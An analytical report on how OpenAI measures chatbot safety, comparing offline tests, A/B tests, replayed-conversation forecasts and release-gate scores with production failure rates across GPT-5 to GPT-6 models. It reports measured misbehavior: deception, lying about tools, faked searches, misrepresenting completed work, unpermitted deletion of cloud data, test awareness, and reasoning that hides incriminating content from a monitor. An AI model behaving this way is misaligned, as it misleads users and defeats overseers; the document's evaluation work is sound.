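These conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A random sample of 100,000 messages would include about ten in the first group. A classifier that found all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases and warns that small changes in its methods can greatly change the numbers.

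The rates also depend on whether OpenAI counts messages or people. In a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages that do. All these percentages describe what users write, not how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind the reductions it reported on live traffic, so nobody outside the company can convert those reductions into failures per 100,000 responses.

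The clinicians' ratings are the only figures in the table that do not depend on an automatic grader. They cover about 1,800 responses and show the smallest improvements. However, their baseline is GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5, which could explain why the improvements are smaller.

Disagreement among the clinicians could also shrink the apparent improvement. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. If each clinician mislabeled 15% of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A fall in the true failure rate from 40% to 12%, a 70% reduction, would then appear in their labels as a fall from 43% to about 23%, a 46% reduction. The clinicians' results are therefore compatible with larger real improvements but don't confirm them.

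The offline figures were not stable either. Sixteen days after the October addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new results for the same two models on tests with the same names. The failure rates for the August and October models were:

| Test | Published in October | Reduction | Published in November | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% to 7.4% | 90% | 74.9% to 5.6% | 93% |
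| Emotional reliance | 49.3% to 2.4% | 95% | 31.2% to 1.4% | 96% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 12.6% to 6.7% | 47% | 10.7% to 10.7% | 0% |
| Self-harm, user seeks instructions | 19.5% to 11.0% | 44% | 14.2% to 5.7% | 60% |

OpenAI does not explain the changes, although it had warned that the new tests might evolve. The August model's failure rate on emotional reliance dropped by more than a third between the two publications, but the improvement from the August model to the October model stayed almost the same. The large offline improvements on the first two tests therefore don't depend on one run. For self-harm, the uncertainty in the offline figures is larger than most gaps anyone might want to measure.

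### Offline and live results that moved in opposite directions

For GPT-5.1, offline tests and A/B tests sometimes gave opposite results on whether a model had improved. The Thinking version's failure rate on the offline test of emotional reliance was 21.5%, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor. But it did better than its predecessor in early A/B tests, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. The Instant version's failure rate on the offline mental health test rose from 5.6% to 11.7%, while the A/B test suggested a slight improvement, with low confidence.

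OpenAI's description of the tests suggests how this can happen. The offline conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI includes bad replies from earlier models in them, so the new model must recover from another model's mistakes. In live use, the previous replies are normally its own, so a model that handles the first few messages well may rarely end up in such a conversation. The reverse could also occur if a model recovers well but is more likely to make mistakes in the first place.

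The disagreement was sharpest for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that deception in A/B traffic before the release fell from 7.7% of responses with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with the new model. In offline tests, deception rose from 17.6% to 25.6% on impossible coding tasks. It rose from 34% to 54% on questions about missing images, or to 89% when the prompt also demanded a strict output format. The rate with broken browsing tools barely changed.

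OpenAI found that some of the image prompts required an answer in a form such as a single integer, and the model gave one instead of saying that there was no image. On some coding tasks that didn't match the code provided, the model tried to build the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign. A developer that used the missing-image test as a gate could have blocked an update that deceived users about a fifth as often as the previous model. The fault was still real, because users who make such requests would get invented answers, but these requests may be rare.

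OpenAI also used prompts resembling past traffic that had led ChatGPT to deceive users. Deception on these prompts fell from 11.8% to 5.4%, a 54% reduction. The improvement was smaller than in live traffic, even though OpenAI had selected these prompts for earlier failures. Prompts that were difficult for the old model may remain difficult for the new one.

The results for cybersecurity requests in the same document show the more familiar pattern, with higher failure rates on production traffic than on synthetic prompts. OpenAI measured how often the models followed its policy on helping with cyberattacks. Failures fell by 90% on synthetic prompts, from 7.0% to 0.7%, and by 75% on what OpenAI labels production traffic, from 13.4% to 3.4%. OpenAI does not say whether the second set came from live responses or from saved prompts. Neither set overlapped with the training data, so memorized examples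 are an unlikely explanation for the gap. A more natural explanation is that synthetic requests differ from real ones.

More recent disagreements between offline and online results remain unexplained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that failures on the main offline self-harm test rose from 7.7% to 10.5%, but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity. Two months later, online experiments with GPT-5.5 Instant again showed no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and OpenAI repeated that commitment.

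An experiment can easily miss an increase of that size. If the old model gave 5 undesirable self-harm responses per 100,000, a developer would need almost three million randomly chosen responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 36% rise. It would need fewer if it first picked out conversations about self-harm, provided its classifier finds them equally well for both models. OpenAI does not say how large an increase its experiments could have detected. It had said the online measurements for GPT-5.1 had wide margins of error because the A/B tests were fairly small and the failures extremely rare.

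## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

OpenAI's deployment simulation tries to estimate, before release, how often a model will fail in production. The company replays ordinary past conversations with the unreleased model, counts the failures and treats the result as a forecast. After release, it can compare the forecast with the new model's real traffic. A/B tests, by contrast, measure a model's behavior only once some users are already talking to it, and many offline tests use prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly.

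### How a simulation works

Williams and colleagues randomly sample messages that users sent to the current model. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message, and the unreleased model then writes the next response in an environment that imitates the real product.

An automated auditor searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet. The team adds any important ones to its list, then freezes the grader's instructions for each behavior on the list. The forecast for each behavior is the share of replayed responses that the grader flags. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations. It checks whether the audit missed a new behavior, whether each known behavior became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were.

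Freezing the graders prevents a change in grading from looking like a forecasting error. But because the same graders score both the replays and production traffic, misbehavior they miss in the replays will probably go unnoticed in production too.

The method generates one response per conversation, so it can't show how the user would react or how mistakes would build up over several turns. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

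### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. They forecast the behavior of each of the last three models from its predecessor's conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, since both models were already in use.

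The graders, which used GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional reliance. The other nine included inventing tool results, falsely claiming to be working in the background, and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task.

The study excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, products built through the developer interface, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore apply to fairly ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and the forecasts could be much less accurate for other traffic.

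### How accurate the forecasts were

The three forecasts, each covering 20 behaviors, give 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

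A high correlation between forecast and outcome is fairly easy to achieve, because some behaviors are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The forecasts are therefore useful mainly if they can predict which behaviors will change.

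The table shows ten of the 20 behaviors, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
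| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

The simulation's best result is its correct prediction that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which is the kind of warning a developer would want before release.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast for emotional reliance implied a slight improvement on GPT-5.2, but the observed rate was two and a half times as high.

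Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, all of them too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a release decision. Chance cannot explain the error for calculator hacking, because at the expected rate of 35 per 100,000, a sample of about 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases. Chance could explain much of the error for extremist content, where the forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 rests on only two or three flagged responses in the same sample.

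Developers can also replay conversations with both the old and the new model and compare the two simulated rates. If the simulation halves both rates, the comparison will still show the right proportional change. Where a production rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Thirteen of these cases involved disallowed content that OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also cover. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and predictions based on the Challenging Prompts were correct in 7. The one case the replays got wrong was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 in the replays but rose from 53 to 89 in production.

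### The preregistered tests

Before GPT-5.4's release, the team filed its forecasts with a public registry, along with three hypotheses and the tests it would use. The first two hypotheses were that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, and more accurate than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 responses.

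To compare forecasts, the team used a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed result. If the grader flagged K of N responses and the forecast rate was p, then:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast equal to the observed rate gets the lowest score. The team averaged the difference between two methods' scores across all behaviors. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favor one as the other. The team therefore recalculated the average for every possible combination of positive and negative signs on the differences. The p-value is the share of combinations that favored the simulation at least as much as the actual average did.

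The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, 2026. After the release of GPT-5.4, the team made the replay environment more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, keeping the same behaviors, measurement period, hypotheses and tests. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were blind to them, but the forecasts came too late to inform the release decision.

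Once the team had seen the outcomes, it found two mistakes that had favored the simulation. A programming error had weakened the estimates from Challenging Prompts. The team had also entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The results at each stage were:

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against Challenging Prompts |
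|---|---|---|
| Original, filed before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised, filed after release | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Revised, after correcting the mistakes | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

In the final analysis, the forecasts did not beat the assumption of no change. They scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors but slightly worse on average. They beat the Challenging Prompts estimates at the usual 5% level, scoring better on six of nine behaviors. But Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts that existed before release passed neither test. The result against Challenging Prompts is also fragile. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs for nine behaviors, 24 were at least as favorable as the real result, and two more would have pushed the p-value above 0.05.

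The average score depends heavily on a few behaviors. The simulation's success in forecasting lies about tools almost exactly offset its poor forecast for fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounted for nearly 90% of the simulation's remaining shortfall compared with assuming no change, so without it the two methods would have scored almost the same.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This defense is reasonable, since developers care most about large changes. But selecting those behaviors guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and a developer can't make that selection before release.

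The third hypothesis held because an audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new kind of misaligned behavior. A behavior at the team's threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and very probably at least ten times. The conclusion also assumes that the audit finds every behavior with at least ten examples. The only evidence that it is this sensitive is retrospective. The team audited a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found the behavior. But calculator hacking was relatively common in GPT-5.1, so the audit might have missed a rarer behavior.

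### Why some forecasts failed

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because the new model's users have different conversations from those in the sample. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's. The full error is the product of two ratios:

forecast / observed = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / observed)

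The first ratio measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. The two effects can cancel out. If older conversations doubled a rate and the replay environment halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

The replay environment accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must have accounted for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it. That would fit calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses a tool as well as on the text of the conversation.

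This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will do. However, the four models came out within about seven months and offered broadly similar features. A major new tool could change what people ask for, and old conversations would contain few examples of the new requests.

OpenAI might also have trained the new model on some of the replayed conversations, since they come from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such conversations. If they didn't, the replays would not be an entirely fresh sample. But GPT-5.4 could not have been trained on conversations that took place after its release, and replaying those gave rates within a factor of about 2.5 of the rates from earlier conversations. Any effect of training was therefore probably modest, unless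 some other difference between the two sets hid it.

The choice of dates may matter more. Williams and colleagues sampled from most of each earlier model's time in use, but later found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. They suggest using only the most recent conversations. The week-to-week variation is also a reason to prefer random assignment to before-and-after comparisons of production rates.

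### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't normally use a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models was better on a behavior 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be correct about half the time. These forecasts are useful to someone with no other data, but they are a weak basis for claiming that an update improved a particular behavior.

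Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviors. The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. For a behavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, predictions in that range would run from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

They also ranked the models on each behavior separately, which is a harder test because general differences in how common the behaviors are can't raise the score. The average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57. Replaying WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, even though replaying OpenAI's private conversations had failed to predict its rate in GPT-5.4.

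Predictions from WildChat were much worse for six behaviors that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. These behaviors included lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors for the six were about 37 times as large as for the rest, though a few extreme misses probably account for most of this difference, since 95% of all the predictions were within a factor of 11. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting, so it is unsurprising that they revealed little about long tasks.

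Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviors rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can often recognize harassment from the answer alone, but it may need the reasoning to tell whether a model that answered confidently was unsure.

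It isn't clear how well replaying WildChat conversations would predict the behavior of other companies' models. The validation used only OpenAI models, and the dataset comes from older versions of the same product. Developers can also download WildChat and train on it, so it might not remain a fresh sample.

### Replaying work by coding agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files or services that have changed since the task was first run. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

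They gave this tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. To check its realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 judge two continuations of the same task, a real one by GPT-5.4 and a simulated one by GPT-5.5, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart.

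OpenAI also reports that when it replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, rates of misaligned behavior were roughly within the margins of error of the real rates. This shows the tool simulator can reproduce a known model's behavior. Predicting a new model's behavior is harder because the new model may call tools the old one never used, and the original conversation then gives less guidance about how those tools would respond.

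### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has included simulations in the system cards for newer models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it replayed conversations from GPT-5.4 and estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 responses might violate its harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and said some estimates were significantly biased. It also suspected that removing personal information from conversations had led the grader to wrongly flag some responses as fabricating facts.

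OpenAI never properly checked the GPT-5.5 forecasts against production. The company explains in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. It promised to make such checks a priority for future cards.

OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. That is less than a sixth of the forecast it made for GPT-5.5 with its earlier method. But when OpenAI replayed conversations with both models using the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the apparent improvement from one card to the next therefore probably comes from the change in measurement rather than from a safer model.

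OpenAI based its predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol on replays of both models. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 50 to 70 per 100,000, and that unacceptable mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%. It also forecast that misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30% and concealing uncertainty by 10%. These were the changes it considered statistically significant. However, its test allowed up to a 10% chance of a false alarm for each behavior and did not correct for testing many behaviors, so one or two of the four changes could easily be due to chance.

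OpenAI also checked the new replay environment by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the method missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

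OpenAI roughly checked one forecast for coding agents. Replays of employees' Codex tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This supports the forecast, although some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on traffic from the model's predecessor.

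OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement on the same kind of test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's responses for serious misbehavior and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for the fall is wide, from about 30% to 69%.

The simulation may have been less realistic for Astra than the earlier one was for GPT-5.5. A judge picked Astra's simulated work over the real work 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, serious flags still fell by about 57%, so expressed awareness does not explain the improvement.

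Some of the fall in flags could come from misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. This explanation is harder to rule out here than it was for GPT-5's deception figures.

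## Gate scores and production rates over four successive models

OpenAI also published each model's scores on Challenging Prompts, the test that served as the baseline for the simulation study's forecasts. Together with the production rates, these scores are a rare public record of how results on one behavioral test and behavior in real use changed from model to model. The record covers nine kinds of disallowed content and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

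### Why OpenAI made a harder test

OpenAI's older standard test checked whether a model would comply with requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. By the time GPT-5 launched, recent models were passing almost every case, and OpenAI wrote that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. Such a test is called saturated. If one model fails two prompts out of 500 and its successor fails one, the failure rate has halved, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

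OpenAI built the replacement test from production conversations that its existing models had not handled well. Like the old test, it covers several languages, but its conversations typically run over many turns. A grader model checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose and therefore warns that the failure rates do not represent average traffic.

When GPT-5.1 came out, Willison complained that OpenAI had published almost nothing about the test beyond the names of its categories. In its system cards, OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, name the models whose failures supplied them, or say whether similar conversations entered the training data. It does say that the test cases for two prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the training cases.

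Some categories appear to be small, judging by their scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, every extremism score matches a whole number of passes out of 53, and every score for non-violent wrongdoing matches a whole number out of 304.

### Whether a poor score can block a launch

OpenAI has not said whether these scores can formally block a release. It says it runs the test without the product's other safeguards to make sure the model's underlying behavior meets "our safety bar", but it doesn't publish a passing mark. The GPT-5.2 card mentions "safety launch requirements" for a different test, of images related to self-harm.

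A model can be released despite scoring significantly worse than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model failed 29.7% of prompts about gore, up from 13.3% for its predecessor, and 19.4% of prompts about sexual content, up from 14.3%. Both increases were statistically significant. OpenAI released the model and pointed to a separate safeguard against graphic erotic content and to extra protections for users under 18. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse than its predecessor in both categories.

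Challenging Prompts is therefore only a proxy for a release gate. It is a reasonable one because OpenAI runs the test before each release and its staff can see which categories need work.

### How far the test and production moved

Williams and colleagues list test and production failure rates for each pair of successive models. The test scores come from the GPT-5.4 system card of March 2026, except those for GPT-5, which the team recalculated because the graders had changed.

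The table shows the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The ratio in the fourth column is the improvement on the test divided by the improvement in production, where each improvement is the old failure rate divided by the new one. A ratio of 1 means test and production results improved equally.

| Category | Test failures | Production failures per 100,000 | Ratio (95% interval) | Ratio with April 2026 test scores |
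|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | 9.4 to 7.2 | 7.4 (1.4–39) | 1.2 |
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 | 3.5 (1.2–10) | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 | 2.8 (1.2–6.9) | 1.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 | 2.5 (0.7–8.5) | 2.3 |
| Violence | 14.5% to 9.1% | 11.3 to 11.4 | 1.6 (0.7–3.6) | 1.6 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | 5.5 to 5.0 | 1.4 (0.4–4.5) | 1.7 |
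| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | 70.4 to 56.0 | 1.2 (0.8–1.9) | 1.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | 23.6 to 13.2 | 1.2 (0.6–2.5) | 0.8 |

Hateful content fell by a factor of nearly 8 on the test and about 2 in production. The models' test scores for sexual content improved, but such content became two-thirds more common in production. The ninth category, extremism, has no ratio because every model scored 100%.

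The geometric mean is a fair average for such changes because a doubling and a halving cancel out. By this measure, failures across the eight categories fell by a factor of 2.6 on the test and 1.2 in production. Taken alone, this step looks like overfitting.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures rose by a factor of 1.9 on the test and 1.4 in production. Overfitting to the test should have made GPT-5.1 look better on the test than in production, but on average it looked worse. Overfitting could explain both this step and the next, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, only if OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to the test more closely than GPT-5.1. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures again rose more on the test (by a factor of 1.5) than in production (1.2). That comparison leaves out non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had no test failures.

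Williams and colleagues had to allow for this exaggeration when they used test scores to forecast GPT-5.4's production rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the three earlier models:

log(production rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

If α is 1, halving the failures on the test corresponds to halving them in production. Fitting the same line to the published rates gives an α below 1 in all eight categories. It is 0.80 for non-violent wrongdoing and 0.16 for hate. For violent wrongdoing and sexual content it is negative, so models that did better on the test did worse in production. Three models are too few to estimate a slope reliably, and random error in the test scores tends to push α towards zero, but the lines also predicted production rates poorly. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the sexual-content prompts, so the negative slope predicted that its production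 rate would fall to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

### Whether the test got the direction right

The test correctly predicted the direction of 16 of the 27 changes in production rates. Guessing would do at least that well about a fifth of the time. Among the 13 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the test predicted the direction correctly for seven.

These counts treat the three extremism changes as misses, because a test that every model passes cannot predict a rise or a fall. Without extremism, the test correctly predicted the direction of 16 of 24 changes overall and 7 of the 10 large ones. That is somewhat better, but the test does have a coverage problem with extremism, whose production rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 while both models had perfect scores.

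The test scores also tended to move together. Scores in all eight of the other categories got worse from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and improved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In production, four rates rose and four fell at the first of these steps, and three rose and five fell at the second. A general trait, such as how readily a model refuses, may largely determine its scores on difficult prompts, while production rates depend more on the particular subject. A change in the grader could also shift the test scores in every category at once.

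A release test can correctly indicate a problem but provide too little evidence to act on. Hate failures on the test rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4, and the production rate later rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000. But in the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI judged the new model to be generally on par with the old one and reported only two statistically significant changes, improvements in non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm. Production rates in both categories also fell, but the declines were small enough that chance could explain them.

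### What chance can explain

The intervals in the table assume 200 prompts per category and 200,000 production responses per model. Williams and colleagues list roughly 200,000 conversations for each of these two models. The actual production samples may have been larger, since GPT-5's published extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is too low to come from 200,000 responses. Larger production samples would not change which of the eight intervals exclude 1.

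Three of the categories do: sexual content involving minors, hate, and sexual content. The result for sexual content involving minors is uncertain because the scores appear to correspond to ten failures for GPT-5.1 and one for GPT-5.2, out of about 115 prompts. With so few prompts, the interval would include 1.

The average over eight categories is more precise. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, test results improved 2.2 times as much as production results, with an interval of 1.5 to 3.2. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, test results worsened 1.3 times as much, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.9. Because the second interval includes 1, chance could explain the larger deterioration on the test, but it probably doesn't explain the larger improvement.

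Some individual categories did diverge between production and the test in that earlier step. Hate rose by a factor of 3.3 in production but only 1.4 on the test, and harassment also rose more in production. Violent and non-violent wrongdoing both became less common in production but got worse on the test, though the interval for non-violent wrongdoing only just excludes 1.

### Scores that change when OpenAI publishes them again

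The test scores have sources of uncertainty besides sampling error. OpenAI has published different scores for the same named models in successive system cards, and the differences are often larger than the improvements the test is meant to measure.

GPT-5.2's failure rate on hate was 7.7% in December 2025, 2.1% in March 2026 and 7.3% in April. The nearly eightfold improvement comes from the March figure. In the December scores, hate failures fell from 17.6% to 7.7%, a factor of 2.3. In the April scores, which OpenAI published in its card for GPT-5.5, they fell from 19.2% to 7.3%, a factor of 2.6. Production improved by a factor of 2.1, so most of the gap between gate and production improvement depends on which card the scores come from.

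The failure rate on prompts about non-violent wrongdoing changed even more. GPT-5.1 failed 16.3% of these prompts in the March card and 1.0% in the April card. The faster Instant version of GPT-5.1 failed 14.7% in OpenAI's card for its launch, 34.4% in the card for GPT-5.3 Instant and 9.3% in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

The choice of scores also changes the averages:

| Average change in failures | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
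|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1.4 times worse | 1.2 times better | 1.2 times worse |
| Test, scores used by Williams and colleagues | 1.9 times worse | 2.6 times better | 1.5 times worse |
| Test, scores from the newer model's launch | 1.4 times worse | 1.9 times better | 1.5 times worse |
| Test, scores from April 2026 | not published | 1.7 times better | 1.2 times better |

(The launch card for GPT-5.2 combines the two kinds of wrongdoing, so that average covers seven categories.)

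With the launch scores, the exaggerated deterioration from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 disappears. With the April scores, the test improved only 1.4 times as much as production from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (95% interval from just under 1 to 2.2), and none of the eight category gaps for that step is statistically significant. For GPT-5.4, the April scores show an average improvement instead of a deterioration. They also wrongly indicate that hate would not get worse, whereas the original scores correctly indicated that it would.

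OpenAI's system cards say that scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and that the evaluations vary somewhat. The August 2026 card adds that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally should not compare its results directly with scores that appear only in earlier cards. If OpenAI updated GPT-5.1 between November 2025 and March 2026, its March score could also describe a slightly different model from the one people used in November.

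### Choosing prompts that earlier models failed

Regression to the mean could produce the exaggeration in both directions, even without overfitting. If OpenAI added conversations on which GPT-5.1 had failed partly by chance, GPT-5.1 would score too low relative to both its predecessor and its successor. The test would then exaggerate both the deterioration and the improvement that followed.

The dates loosely fit this explanation. When GPT-5.1 launched, before OpenAI could have collected many of the model's production failures, the test showed the same average deterioration as production. The larger figure appeared in the scores from March. But OpenAI doesn't say that it added such conversations, and a change in graders could have had the same effect.

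A model can also improve more on difficult prompts than on ordinary ones. Suppose 61% of GPT-5.1's hateful responses in production came from conversations like those in the test. If these responses fell as much as the March scores suggest and the rest did not change, the production rate would fall by a factor of 2.1, which matches the observed drop. The smaller improvement in production would then be due to the mix of conversations rather than overfitting.

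### Different conversations and different weeks

People using GPT-5.2 had different conversations from those using GPT-5.1, which can greatly affect the measured rates. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue GPT-5.1's conversations, disallowed sexual content fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000, the one large change that the simulation got wrong. The rate was 100 per 100,000 when GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations.

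On the same conversations, GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessor, as the test had indicated. Unless the replay software changed between runs, the rise in production came mostly from changes in the conversations. OpenAI had noticed that the Instant version of GPT-5.2 refused fewer requests for sexualized text, which may have encouraged people to ask for more of it. GPT-5.2's earlier replies could also have steered conversations toward such text.

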